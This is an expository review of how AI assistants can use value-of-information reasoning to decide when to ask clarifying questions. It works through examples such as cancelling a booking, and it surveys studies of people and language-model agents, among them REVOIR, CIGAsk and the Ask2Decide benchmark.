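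Without asking, the assistant should do nothing, because cancelling either booking has an expected utility of −9. It could ask one question or both:

- If it asks which booking she means, it can cancel the right one, for an expected utility of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2. The question is worth 2.
- If it asks only whether cancelling would serve her despite the lost deposit, a no leaves it doing nothing. After a yes, it still has to guess which booking to cancel, and the guess is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 20 = −5. It does nothing either way, so the question is worth 0.
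- If it asks both, it cancels the right booking whenever she accepts the loss. The two answers together are worth 0.8 × 10 = 8.

The two questions are worth a total of 2 when valued separately, but asking both is worth 8, so their values do not add, as in Howard's tender. Once the assistant knows which booking Alice means, the value of asking about the deposit rises from 0 to 6. Information gain does add here, with 1 bit from the first question and about 0.72 bits from the second.

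But the assistant does not have to ask about meaning first. Suppose we subtract 3 for each question it asks. Asking which booking she means and then asking about the deposit has a net value of 8 − 6 = 2. Asking about the deposit first has a net value of 2.6, because the assistant can skip the second question if she minds losing the deposit.

The assistant could do better still by asking, "Shall I cancel the lunch and lose the deposit?" Alice agrees only if she means the lunch and accepts the loss. The probability of this is 0.4, so the proposal is worth 4. If she refuses, the assistant can propose cancelling the dinner. This plan takes 1.6 questions on average and has a net value of 8 − 1.6 × 3 = 3.2. Each proposal is both a clarifying question and an act of deferring, and if Alice agrees, the assistant learns both what she meant and what she values.

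### From values to a signal

The table leaves out how the two unknowns are related. Alice's values help determine what she intends, her intention determines what she says, and her words reach the assistant as a signal, such as a sound recording or a typed message. Write v for her values, i for her intention, u for her utterance and s for the signal. By Bayes' rule, the assistant's belief after receiving the signal is

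P(v, i | s) ∝ P(v) × P(i | v) × [sum over u of P(u | i) × P(s | u)],

where ∝ means "is proportional to".

Each link can fail separately. A speech recogniser may mishear "Friday", "the Friday booking" may fit two bookings, and Alice may have decided to cancel without remembering the deposit. Asking her to repeat herself addresses the first problem and asking "Lunch or dinner?" addresses the second, but neither addresses the third. Even if the assistant hears every word and understands what she intends, there is still a 20% chance that cancelling would be a mistake.

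DeepListener had separate variables for the user's goal, the intention behind the user's words and the recogniser's report, but its utilities were fixed. In many assistance games, the human's values are unknown, but the assistant observes exactly what she does and never mishears an order. The shared formula cannot correct either omission, because it values information only about the unknowns that the designer has included.

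### What a person can tell the assistant

Alice nearly always knows which booking she meant, but she may not know how much she would mind losing the deposit until she has lost it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, cite evidence that people's assessments of their own values can change with something as trivial as the order of the questions. Her answer about the deposit is therefore a noisy signal. If she has said which booking she means but her answer about the deposit is right only 75% of the time, that answer is worth 2.5 instead of 6.

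The person who can explain a request may also not be the person it affects. A colleague who passes on Alice's message may know which booking she meant but not whether she would mind losing the deposit. Other evidence can help with both questions. A calendar with only one Friday booking settles which one she meant, and records of earlier cancellations may show how she feels about losing deposits.

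An answer about meaning usually helps with only one request. "The lunch" does not tell the assistant what to do next Friday, though it may learn something about how Alice uses the word "booking". An answer about values can be useful for years. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, studied a similar difference between instructions, which tell a listener what to do, and descriptions, which say what is good or bad. In their model, a speaker who expects the listener to make H choices picks words to maximise

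(1/H) × reward from the present choice + (1 − 1/H) × average reward from future choices.

Instructions are best when H is 1, and descriptions are better when H is large. In an experiment testing this, 99 people played mushroom guides advising tourists. For each tourist, they could either name a mushroom to pick or state the value of a feature, such as spots. Participants preferred instructions when the tourist would visit only the patch the guide could see, and descriptions when the tourist would go on to unknown patches. Almost all of them used both. This shows that people adapt what they say to how the listener will use it. But the experimenters had told participants what every feature was worth, so the results don't show whether people can describe their own values equally well.

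It is often easier to list the possible meanings of a request than the possible values behind it. Alice has only two Friday bookings she could mean, but if her taste in flights depends on eight features and each can matter to her in five ways, there are 390,625 possible sets of preferences. The difference is one of degree, since a request such as "Sort out Friday" also has many possible meanings. *Rational Clarification* treats intents written in ordinary language as too numerous to list, so it has a language model propose a few and weights them by how well they fit the conversation. If the right one is missing, the assistant may use its questions to choose between wrong ones.

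A clear instruction settles what someone meant, but it may leave uncertainty about what they value unchanged. If Alice says "Cancel the Friday lunch", asking about the deposit is still worth 6. But suppose she adds that she knows she will lose the deposit, and suppose someone who minded losing it would be a tenth as likely to say this as someone who didn't. The chance that she minds then falls from 20% to about 2.4%, and the question is worth only about 0.7. An instruction is therefore better evidence of the speaker's values when the speaker knew more about its consequences.

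### Working out what a speaker meant

People resolve much ambiguity without asking. The philosopher Paul Grice argued that listeners assume a speaker is trying to be helpful and ask themselves what a helpful speaker would have meant. Rational speech act models turn this idea into a calculation, and Scontras, Tessler and Franke (2021), in *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework*, set it out in three steps:

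1. A literal listener hears utterance u and rules out every meaning m of which u is false. This gives a belief P_lit(m | u).
2. A speaker who wants to convey m chooses u with probability proportional to exp(α × [log P_lit(m | u) − cost of u]), where α measures how reliably the speaker picks the best words.
3. A pragmatic listener works backwards from the speaker by Bayes' rule, so P(m | u) ∝ P(m) × P(u | m).

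In their example, there are three objects: a blue square, a blue circle and a green square. The speaker can use only one word from "blue", "green", "square" and "circle", all equally easy to say. A literal listener who hears "blue" would think the blue square and the blue circle equally likely. But a speaker who meant the circle could have said "circle", which fits nothing else. With α = 1, this speaker says "circle" two-thirds of the time and "blue" one-third. A speaker who meant the blue square would say "blue" half the time, because "square" is just as ambiguous. A pragmatic listener who hears "blue" therefore gives the blue square a probability of (1/2)/(1/2 + 1/3) = 0.6. With α = 4, this rises to about 0.89.

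This reasoning does not help with Alice's request. "Lunch" and "dinner" would have been equally clear, so her using neither is no evidence about which she meant. The assistant still has to ask.

The basic model deals only with meaning. The speaker's utility is the logarithm of the probability the listener assigns to the intended meaning, so it measures information but not its consequences. *PleaSQLarify* (2026) applies the model in this way to database queries, where a user's question may correspond to several formal queries and the system narrows them down step by step. Sumers and colleagues changed the speaker's objective to the reward the listener would go on to earn. A listener who reasoned about such a speaker, without knowing how far ahead the speaker was thinking, earned an average of 0.94 on future choices in the mushroom task, compared with 0.79 for one who took the words literally.

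Goodman and Frank (2016), in *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference*, report that the model closely predicted how people divided $100 of bets between possible objects. They point out that the model describes what listeners assume about speakers. Real speakers can be self-centred and make mistakes, and often say more than they need to. An assistant must therefore also judge whether a speaker's hints are reliable. In *When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026), language models identified one of two speakers as easier to follow, but attributed this to the other speaker leaving things out rather than to how reliable each speaker's hints were.

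### Preferences in the choice of words

If Alice asks for "the JetBlue flight", she may like JetBlue, or she may just be pointing out a flight that happens to be JetBlue's. Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022), in *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, allow for both. Their speaker has a reward function θ and chooses an utterance u in a situation M with probability

P(u | θ, M) = α × P_action(u | θ, M) + (1 − α) × P_reward(u | θ).

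(This α is a weight between 0 and 1, unrelated to the α in the speech act model.) The first part describes someone who picks words to get the right flight now, and the second describes someone who picks words to express general preferences. In the chain above, the second part adds a link from values to words that bypasses the intention to book a particular flight.

Suppose the assistant thinks there is a 50% chance that Alice likes JetBlue in general. If she is only pointing out a flight, she would say "the JetBlue flight" with probability 0.2 whether or not she likes the airline. If she is describing her tastes, the probability is 0.4 if she likes it and 0.05 if she doesn't. If the assistant weights these two possibilities equally (α = 0.5), hearing the phrase raises its belief that she likes JetBlue to 0.3/(0.3 + 0.125), or about 71%. An assistant that assumed she was only pointing out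 a flight would stay at 50%, and one that assumed she was describing her tastes would go to 89%.

Lin and colleagues tested this on conversations between pairs of online workers. One worker had randomly assigned preferences about flights and described the best of three options. In later rounds, the second worker could either guess which new flight the first would want or ask for another description. Both earned more for correct guesses made without help. The model used the descriptions to pick the best flight from new sets of three. It was right 59.1% of the time, compared with 52.8% for a version that considered only which flight the words referred to and 57.8% for one that considered only how they described the worker's preferences. Knowing three of the eight preferences exactly, and nothing about the others, would have given 60.2%.

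Most of the improvement over the first version therefore came from treating words as evidence about values. Descriptions helped most early on, because people first mentioned what mattered most to them. Later descriptions tended to repeat earlier ones, while each new choice of flight continued to add information. The test used the 91 highest-scoring games out of 813, so it probably overstates how well the method would work on ordinary conversations. The language model is also long obsolete, but the ambiguity the researchers identified remains. Someone who says "the cheap jetblue flight" may like the airline or may only be identifying a flight. The researchers leave it to future work to have the system ask which one the person means.

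In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) used a later version of the task without the user's words. Language models recommended flights after seeing only which ones a simulated user chose, so what the user wanted in each round was clear and only the values behind it were unknown. After five rounds, an ideal Bayesian assistant was right 81% of the time, while three small language models were right 37% or 38%, little better than guessing. After training on the Bayesian assistant's recommendations, including its wrong guesses, the models reached 68% to 76%, compared with 53% to 62% after training on the correct answers. The improvement carried over to recommending hotels and shopping online.

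Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, examined the internals of one of these models. The version trained on the Bayesian assistant's recommendations agreed with that assistant 84% of the time, and the version trained on correct answers agreed 69% of the time. Both versions contained information about the user's preferences, but the second did not use all of it in its recommendations. Copying the first version's beliefs into the second closed only part of the gap. A system can therefore learn something about a person's values and still not act on it, in which case a further question about those values would be partly wasted.

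### Preferences and mistakes

All of these methods assume a particular link between what people want and what they do. Armstrong and Mindermann show that without such an assumption, an observer can't work out what people want from their behaviour alone. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns a reward function into behaviour and includes all of the person's biases and mistakes. The observer sees only the behaviour, p(R). Even if the observer knows what the person would do in every possible situation, any reward function fits that behaviour when combined with a suitable planner.

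Suppose Alice always turns down expensive hotels. She may dislike the price and act on that preference. She may love expensive hotels but always choose the opposite of what she wants. Or she may have no preferences and turn them down by reflex. All three explanations predict the same behaviour, so watching her for longer cannot show which is correct.

It would be natural to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. But reversing both takes only a short extra instruction, so the Alice who always defeats her own wishes is almost as simple as the sensible one. The Alice who acts by reflex is probably simpler than either, because a realistic account must also specify which of her choices are mistakes and how bad they are. (The argument that a realistic account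 is more complex is informal, and the results depend on using a reasonable programming language.)

This can make asking worthless. In the first hotel example, a question to Alice was worth 9. If the assistant thought she was equally likely to always report her preferences or always report the opposite, a yes would be just as likely whether or not the hotel suited her, and asking would be worth nothing. To learn from her answers, the assistant has to assume something about what people tend to want or how they tend to go wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and argue that people must share many of them, since they often agree about when someone is being irrational.

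The same problem arises with utterances in principle, because speaking is a kind of behaviour and a model of the speaker takes the place of the planner. If α is negative in the speech act model, the speaker prefers misleading words, and a listener who assumes this will reverse the usual interpretation. Asking Alice whether she is being rational does not solve the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann note that such self-assessments vary with a person's history and with how someone presents the issue, so they need interpreting too.

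In practice, the assumptions needed to recover what someone meant are much less controversial than those needed to recover what they value. Speech act models take the ordinary meanings of words as given, and nobody seriously disputes what Alice means by "lunch", because many other people use the word the same way. But sensible people disagree about which choices are mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which people gave different answers about what was rational in Allais's puzzle, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Some evidence also suggests that people describe values honestly. In the mushroom experiment, participants could have led tourists to better choices by exaggerating how good a feature was, but they regularly gave the true value instead.

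### Intentions that express values

One objection to separating meaning from value is that people's intentions express their values. Alice may want to cancel the lunch because she is dreading it. An assistant that knew this might raise its probability that she means the lunch from 50% to 95%. Cancelling the lunch without asking would then be worth 0.9, and the value of asking which booking she meant would fall from 2 to 1.1. The assistant can also infer values from what she says, as when it treats "the JetBlue flight" as evidence that she likes JetBlue. On this view, designers have good reason to put both meaning and value into one hidden state.

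That shows the two are related, but not that they are the same. Alice could mean the lunch whether or not she minds losing the deposit, and if she doesn't mind, she could still mean either booking. A single hidden state can represent both what she means and what she values, as long as it keeps these possibilities distinct. An assistant that confuses them might take a clear instruction as proof that cancelling is good for her, and never mention the deposit. Or it might decide she would be better off keeping the lunch and conclude that she must have meant the dinner. The second mistake is harder for her to notice and correct, because the assistant has presented a disagreement about what is good for her as an interpretation of what she said.

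The objection is stronger when the meaning of the words depends on the speaker's standards. If Alice asks for "somewhere quiet", what she means depends partly on which noises bother her. She may never have considered whether church bells count, in which case she had no earlier intention for the assistant to discover. Asking about the bells prompts her to decide, and her answer settles both what she means and what she values.

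## Do people and language-model agents ask when asking is worth it?

An assistant that follows the formula asks a question when its value of information exceeds its cost. Until recently, hardly anyone had tested whether people do anything similar. Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) ran two such experiments in *Act or Clarify?*. They predicted that people would ask more when they were unsure what someone wanted, and that this uncertainty would matter most when the alternatives to asking had large downsides.

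### Drinks and cabinets

In the first experiment, 125 participants decided how to answer a question. In one scenario, they were a bartender whose customer asked, "What drinks do you have?" The bar had two cocktails and two soft drinks, or four of each. Customers were either equally likely to want each kind or almost certain to want one particular kind. Participants could list everything, list only one kind, or ask a clarifying question.

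When the bar had eight drinks, participants asked more often if they were unsure what the customer wanted. When it had four, being unsure made no clear difference to how often they asked, and they tended to list all four drinks instead of asking.

The EVPI explains this pattern. Let ε be the probability that the customer wants the less likely kind of drink, and let δ be the effort of reciting the full list. Listing the right kind is worth 1, listing the wrong kind is worth 0, and listing everything is worth 1 − δ. A bartender who knew what the customer wanted could always get 1. Guessing falls short of that by ε on average and listing everything falls short by δ, so

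EVPI = min(ε, δ).

Asking is therefore worth little if the bartender can guess well or if the whole list is short. Tsvilodub and colleagues call this value expected regret. From participants' choices, they estimated δ at about 0.32 for eight drinks and 0.11 for four, and ε at about 0.49 when the customer's preference was open and 0.17 when it was fairly clear. With eight drinks, the EVPI is then about 0.32 for an unsure bartender and 0.17 for a fairly sure one. With four drinks, it is about 0.11 for both.

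Their model makes the probability of asking rise smoothly with the EVPI:

P(ask) = 1/(1 + exp(−τ(EVPI − c))).

The average estimates were 3.6 for τ and 0.18 for c. At these values, the model predicts that with eight drinks, an unsure bartender asks about 62% of the time and a fairly sure one about 49%. With four drinks, both ask about 44% of the time. If the model is right, the value of a question influences whether people ask it but does not fully determine their choice.

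The model fitted the data better than three alternatives, but two of these could not predict any variation in asking. One assumed that reciting the list takes no effort and the other that the bartender is never unsure, and either assumption makes the EVPI zero in every condition. The third averaged the regret over all possible replies instead of using the best one.

The second experiment varied how much harm a mistake would do. Its 120 participants read scenarios and rated, from 0 to 100, how likely they were to give each response. In one scenario, a friend says "Get me a pot from the cabinet!" in a kitchen with one, two or three closed cabinets, and opening the wrong one does little harm. In a scenario where a mistake is more harmful, the participant might break down the wrong door with a sledgehammer.

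Having two possible cabinets instead of one raised the rating for a clarifying question by about 20 points, averaged over all the scenarios of this kind. Adding a third made no further difference. More harmful mistakes raised the rating by about 4.5 points. There is only weak evidence that uncertainty mattered more when mistakes did more harm, as Tsvilodub and colleagues predicted. Some uncertainty raised the rating by 21.2 points when mistakes were more harmful and 18.6 when they were less harmful, but the intervals overlap widely and the paper reports no test of the difference. The prediction is clearly supported only by the results for the bartenders, for whom the downside was the effort of a long answer.

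The third cabinet doesn't show whether people ask whenever they are unsure or compare the EVPI with the cost of asking, because neither experiment varied that cost. A guess fails half the time with two cabinets and two-thirds of the time with three, so the EVPI is a third higher with three. But someone who compared the EVPI with a small cost of asking would ask in both cases.

### Getting the numbers from a language model

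A program that applies the formula to an ordinary request needs probabilities for what the user might want and how the user might answer. Dong and colleagues get both from a language model, without training it:

1. The model gives a probability for each possibility, such as each of 15 diseases.
2. It writes a few questions with a fixed set of answers, such as yes or no.
3. For each question, it predicts how the user would answer if each possibility were true. Weighting these predictions by the probabilities gives the chance of each answer.
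4. For each possible answer, the program adds the imagined exchange to the conversation and has the model state its probabilities again.
5. From these numbers, the program computes each question's value of information and subtracts the cost of asking.
6. If any question has a positive result, the program asks the one with the highest. Otherwise it acts.

Unlike Rao and Daumé's score, this one includes the value of acting now, so it can show when to stop asking as well as what to ask.

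Dong and colleagues tested the method with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are now old models, on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight recommendations and online shopping. Identifying an animal earned 1 point and a correct diagnosis earned 10. In one pair of examples, each question reduced the score by 0.05. The method stopped after eight questions about the animal, when it had the right answer but was only 55% confident. A baseline that stopped only at 90% confidence asked 17. For the diagnosis, the baseline reached 90% confidence after nine questions and was wrong, while the method kept asking and changed its answer.

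The rivals included asking a fixed number of questions and asking until the model reached a set confidence. Dong and colleagues tuned these for each task and cost, and report that their untuned method matched or beat the best of them in 18 of 20 conditions. These are the scores for Gemini 2.5 Flash on the combined animal and medical game:

| Cost per question | Value of information | Best tuned rival |
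|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 (never asking) |

The largest margin, 1.36, is at a cost of 0.05, but an appendix gives a margin of 0.26 (4.05 against 3.79) for the same model, game and cost. Some of the results described as "matched" are ones where the method scored slightly lower. With GPT-4.1 and a cost of 0.01, it scored 14.14, while a rival that asked as many questions as the rules allowed scored 14.40.

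At the two highest costs, the program did worse than if it had never asked. It asks only when it expects to gain, so if its estimates were right, it should do at least as well on average. The score of −0.96 suggests that it overestimated what the answers were worth.

One possible reason is that the model's probabilities are wrong. Dong and colleagues checked how often its top guess was right at each level of confidence, and found that confidence matched accuracy reasonably well for animals but less well for diagnoses. This check is partial because the value of a question also depends on the probabilities of the other possibilities and on the predicted answers.

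Step 4 could also inflate the estimates. Under Bayes' rule, posteriors must average to the prior, but a language model's restated probabilities may not. Take the first hotel example, where the assistant is 70% sure that the hotel suits Alice and booking is worth 5. Suppose it considers an irrelevant question, and the model's probability rises to 80% after either answer. Booking then appears to be worth 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 30 = 10, so the program assigns a value of 5 to a worthless question. If the model grows more confident just because the conversation is longer, the program will ask too many questions.

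### When the user can correct the result

These calculations all treat the assistant's action as final, but people often let an assistant try something and then correct it. Suppose Alice can undo a bad booking at once, for a loss of 3 instead of 30. Booking without asking is worth 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 3 = 13.1, and asking first is worth 0.7 × 20 − 2 = 12, where the 2 is for the interruption, so the assistant should book and let her correct any mistake.

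*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* presents a method called REVOIR for an assistance game whose moves are messages. When the conversation ends, the players receive a shared reward minus a penalty for the messages. In one test, the penalty for a message is zero up to a set number of words, then rises with each extra word and reaches 1 at twice that number.

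REVOIR only approximates the best policy. For ambiguous questions, it considers five interpretations at a time. A language model writes five possible clarifying questions and simulates one reply to each question for each interpretation. Since the assistant cannot see the true reward, the model estimates that as well. REVOIR then compares two values:

- The value of asking is the expected reward from acting after the reply, minus the cost of the messages.
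- The value of acting now is the expected reward of the best current answer. If the user can correct that answer, REVOIR adds the chance of a correction times the net reward from trying again. It takes that chance to be one minus the probability of the likeliest interpretation.

The first test used 2,000 ambiguous questions, such as who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, which has several film versions. With a small Llama model and the highest word limit, REVOIR asked an average of 5.6 questions when its answer was final. When the user could correct the answer, it asked 2.6 questions and received 1.3 corrections, and its answers were about as good as before. A version that maximised information gain asked almost as many questions when the user could correct the answer (8.5, plus 1.7 corrections) as when the answer was final (9.1).

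Asking improved quality modestly. On a scale from 0 to 1, REVOIR scored between 0.54 and 0.57, while the same model scored 0.49 when it answered without asking and 0.62 when it had seen the right answer. REVOIR's clearer advantage over maximising information gain was that it needed fewer questions.

Giving a model more time to reason was no substitute for this calculation. With GPT-5.4-mini, more reasoning led to fewer clarifying questions and did not consistently improve the answers. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite did best when it covered several interpretations in one answer, which scored higher than any method that asked a question. When asked about Santa, for example, it listed the actors from four versions. The scoring did not penalise length, so the model could list several answers without losing points for a longer response.

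In the second test, an assistant prepared meals for a simulated person with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences when it had other people's preferences as examples. A model trained to ask questions for this task satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. REVOIR had to ask all its questions before it started cooking, so it could not wait to see which ones mattered.

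### Training a model to ask

REVOIR makes many calls to a language model before each decision. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, instead train a model so that it asks useful questions without calculating anything. Their method, CIGAsk, scores each question by how much the user's reply helps a frozen copy of the model predict the right answer:

gain = log P(right answer | conversation with the reply) − log P(right answer | same conversation without it).

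If the reply raises the probability of the right answer from 0.4 to 0.9, the gain is log(0.9/0.4), or about 0.81 with natural logarithms. Li and colleagues call this counterfactual information gain. Its average over the answers and replies that the frozen copy expects would equal the ordinary information gain about the answer, so neither measure accounts for some wrong answers being worse than others.

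This score can help train a model in what to ask, but it applies only when the model asks something. Training therefore also rewards the model for judging correctly whether to ask. The model gains 0.3 for asking about a request that annotators labelled ambiguous. It loses 0.3 if it doesn't ask about such a request, or if it asks about a clear one. A further reward depends on the accuracy of the final answer.

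In one test item, a financial table covers 2018 and 2019, and the user asks for "the operating loss carryforward amount". An untrained model asked for more context, received a restatement of the question and gave the wrong figure. The trained model asked which period the user meant and answered correctly. Across all the financial questions, Li and colleagues report that the trained model's accuracy, measured by word overlap with the correct answer, was 0.795. Accuracy was 0.744 when training left out the score for each question and 0.736 when it left out the bonus for deciding when to ask. It fell to 0.607 when the model being trained scored its own questions.

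The trained model asked clarifying questions on 87% of the ambiguous requests and 26% of the clear ones. It did much better than an untrained model that could choose when to ask, which asked on 33% of the ambiguous requests and 41% of the clear ones. But only 16% of the requests in this dataset are ambiguous. If the test set has the same share, about three in five of the trained model's questions were about clear requests.

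CIGAsk also does not learn to judge whether a question is worth asking. The labels record whether a request has more than one reading, and the bonus is the same size whether a mistake would be trivial or disastrous. The training signal therefore does not distinguish between a hospital and a quiz app, although they would need different behaviour.

### When an answer comes too late

In long tasks, an assistant must also decide when to ask. An agent writing a quarterly report may spend 30 steps building the wrong table before it learns that the user meant fiscal quarters. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured the effect of such delays. They gave agents 84 tasks with a piece of information missing, then supplied it at set points, whether or not the agent would have asked. They defined each point as a share of the steps that an agent with full instructions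 needed.

The table gives the probability that at least one of three attempts succeeded. The tool-use tasks come from the MCP-Atlas benchmark and the coding tasks from SWE-Bench Pro. A missing goal means the agent hasn't been told what to produce, and a missing input means it hasn't been told which data to use.

| Missing information | Never | At 90% | At 70% | At 50% | At 30% | At 10% | From the start |
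|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, tool use | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Input, tool use | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Goal, coding | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| Input, coding | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.83 |

In the tool-use tasks, learning the goal early was worth nearly as much as knowing it from the start, but most of that benefit had gone by 30%. The benefit of learning the input was smaller and faded more slowly. Gulati and colleagues explain this with a bound on the value of information at time t:

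value at t ≤ value at the start × (1 − C(t)),

where C(t) is the share of the agent's actions so far that depended on the missing information. Nearly every step depends on the goal, while only some depend on a particular input.

They also state that clarification after the midpoint is worse than none. The coding results contradict this, since an agent that learned the goal 90% of the way through still succeeded much more often than one that never learned it. In the tool-use tasks, clarification at 90% did seem to do harm, but that result rests on only 28 combinations of task and model. By Good's theorem, an agent that could ignore the message without penalty would not expect to do worse by receiving it, so if the harm is real, the agent probably handled the interruption badly.

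Gulati and colleagues also ran 300 sessions in which models could choose when to ask. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, on average 43% of the way through the task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Gulati and colleagues conclude that none of these models, now about a year old, asked at the best time. But the sessions used simulated office tasks, where the timing of a clarification had not reliably affected success, and their estimate of the best time pools results from these tasks with those from other benchmarks. The sessions clearly show that the models differed greatly in how often they asked, but are weaker evidence that asking earlier would have helped.

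### Facts that change the plan

Judging whether an agent asks the right questions requires knowing what each answer would have been worth. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) obtains these values by using planning problems that a computer can solve exactly. Its benchmark, Ask2Decide, has 43 tasks, such as routing vehicles or scheduling nurses. The agent gets a request and incomplete records, and an operator has the missing facts.

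They score a plan by its loss, which is 0 for the best plan, 1 for one that nobody could carry out, and otherwise the fraction by which the plan falls short, up to 1. The value of a fact is

Δ = min over plans of max(loss if the fact holds, loss if it does not).

Δ is the minimax regret from preference elicitation, so it requires no probabilities. If an agent gives the fact probability p, its EVPI is the smallest value, over all plans, of p × (loss if the fact holds) + (1 − p) × (loss if it does not). For each plan, this weighted average cannot exceed the larger of the two losses, so the EVPI cannot exceed Δ. If Δ is zero, the fact is not worth asking about, whatever the value of p.

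In one task, two vehicles take passengers door to door, and the operator knows that the first must be back by 10:00 instead of 11:40. For an agent that has only the records, this fact has a Δ of 0.353. The operator also knows that the second vehicle must be back by 10:40. This fact has a Δ of zero because the same plan is best either way, even though it sounds just as important. In a sweet-making task, a new price for maltose changes the best recipe. A new price for glucose syrup lowers the profit but leaves the best recipe the same, so it has no value once the agent knows the other facts.

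Tang and colleagues paired facts that change the plan with look-alikes that do not, and counted how many of each the agents learned before submitting their first plan:

| Model | Questions per task | Facts that matter | Look-alikes | Loss of first plan | Loss when told everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 52% | 41% | 0.60 | 0.03 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 39% | 32% | 0.80 | 0.06 |
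| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 43% | 38% | 0.82 | 0.26 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 3% | 0% | 0.98 | 0.17 |

Most of these recent models plan well when they have all the facts, but when they had to ask for them, between 58% and 98% of their first plans were impossible to carry out. They learned the facts that mattered only slightly more often than the look-alike facts. On the 17 large tasks that a solver could settle exactly, the difference disappeared. GPT-6.1 Sol asked an average of 11.2 questions on these tasks and learned 37% of the facts that mattered and 39% of the look-alikes.

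The benchmark's operator answers only questions about specific objects, so "Any other constraints?" gets no useful reply. This rule stops an agent from collecting everything with one question, but it also makes asking harder than it might be in an office, where a dispatcher might well answer. The results are therefore better evidence about how agents choose between specific questions than about how much they could learn from a helpful colleague.

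The agents could revise a rejected plan twice, which hid much of the difference in how well they asked. GLM-5.3 Flash asked almost nothing, yet its loss fell from 0.98 to 0.62 after revision. REVOIR's results suggest that relying on revision may be sensible when plans are easy to revise. But Tang and colleagues told the agents that the first plan would go ahead and count for the score, so the agents had good reason to ask before planning.

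### Beliefs, utilities and planning ahead

An agent that fails to ask about the first vehicle's return time may have been too sure that the records were right, underestimated the harm from a late return, or considered each question only on its own. Tang and colleagues' comparison with fully informed agents separates missing information from poor planning, but it does not show which of these errors kept the agent from asking.

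Inaccurate beliefs are the best-documented cause of poor decisions about when to ask. They are the most likely reason that Dong and colleagues' program asked too much when questions carried a high penalty. An agent can also overlook a possibility. For example, it won't ask when a vehicle is due back unless it considers that the recorded time might be out of date.

We learn less from the experiments about unknown utilities and costs, because the researchers mostly supplied them. Dong and colleagues told their program that a diagnosis was worth ten times as much as an animal and that a question cost 0.05, and they scored it with the same numbers. Their method replaces a confidence threshold with utilities and a cost that somebody still has to set, although they describe it as parameter-free. Tsvilodub and colleagues had the same difficulty when they studied people. They did not extend their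 model to the second experiment, partly because they saw no obvious common scale for a tediously long answer and a broken door.

Both REVOIR and the method of Dong and colleagues are limited by one-step planning. In the vehicle task, a 25-minute limit on each ride has a Δ of zero for an agent that has only the records, but 0.141 for one that knows the other facts. A one-step agent would ask about the limit only if it had already asked some of the other questions because they were worth asking on their own. None of these experiments compares one-step planning with longer planning under the same beliefs and utilities, so the size of the error from one-step planning is unknown.

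### What simulated users cannot show

In nearly all of these tests of language models, a program played the user. To check what difference this makes, Tang and colleagues had 19 people play the operator in 79 sessions. After a wrong plan, 43% of the people's replies left out the fact that would have corrected it, often just saying that the plan was wrong. An ordinary simulated operator left it out 7% of the time. When the researchers adjusted the simulator to imitate the human replies, it left the fact out 48% of the time.

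In a smaller check in *Rational Clarification*, nine people read conversations and judged whether the final answer would have satisfied them. They agreed with 64 of the simulated user's 71 acceptances but only 8 of its 18 rejections. Real users might therefore accept answers that the simulated user rejected, which would reduce the benefit of asking first. The study also tested an inattentive simulated user that dismissed one question in five, and REVOIR still did well. This shows that the method can cope with one kind of unhelpful reply, which the researchers chose themselves.

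The designer also sets what a simulated user wants. Li and colleagues' simulator, for example, receives the user's true intent before the conversation starts. This is a fair model of somebody who knows which year they meant, so these tests can reveal a good deal about meaning uncertainty. But it models someone like Alice poorly, because she may not know how much she would mind losing a deposit until it happens, while a simulated user's answer about its values can be wrong only if the designer makes it wrong.

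A simulation also can't measure how much a question burdens the person answering it. A program does not lose its train of thought or start approving proposals without reading them, so the penalty of 0.05 per question and the word limits are assumptions about people. Tang and colleagues did study people, but those participants were reading from notes about somebody else's vehicles. To measure the burden, researchers would have to interrupt people who were busy with their own work.

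## What did assistance games add to what was already known?

Decision analysts had been calculating the value of information for more than fifty years when the first papers on assistance games appeared in 2016. The argument that an assistant unsure of a person's reward will ask questions and accept correction combines six claims, most of which predate assistance games.

Some of the claims have more than one plausible date. Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer set out in 1961 how to decide whether information is worth obtaining, but the rule took its familiar form for computer assistants in 1999, when Horvitz's LookOut used it to decide whether to interrupt its user. The economist Richard Cyert and the statistician Morris DeGroot studied people who learn their own uncertain utilities from experience in the 1970s, while Chajewska, Koller and Parr's program for prenatal testing, which asked about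 someone else's utilities, came in 2000. Earlier statements may turn up, as Ramsey's did.

| Claim | Earliest clear statement |
|---|---|
| Free information never lowers expected utility | Ramsey, before 1930 (published in 1990); Hosiasson, 1931 |
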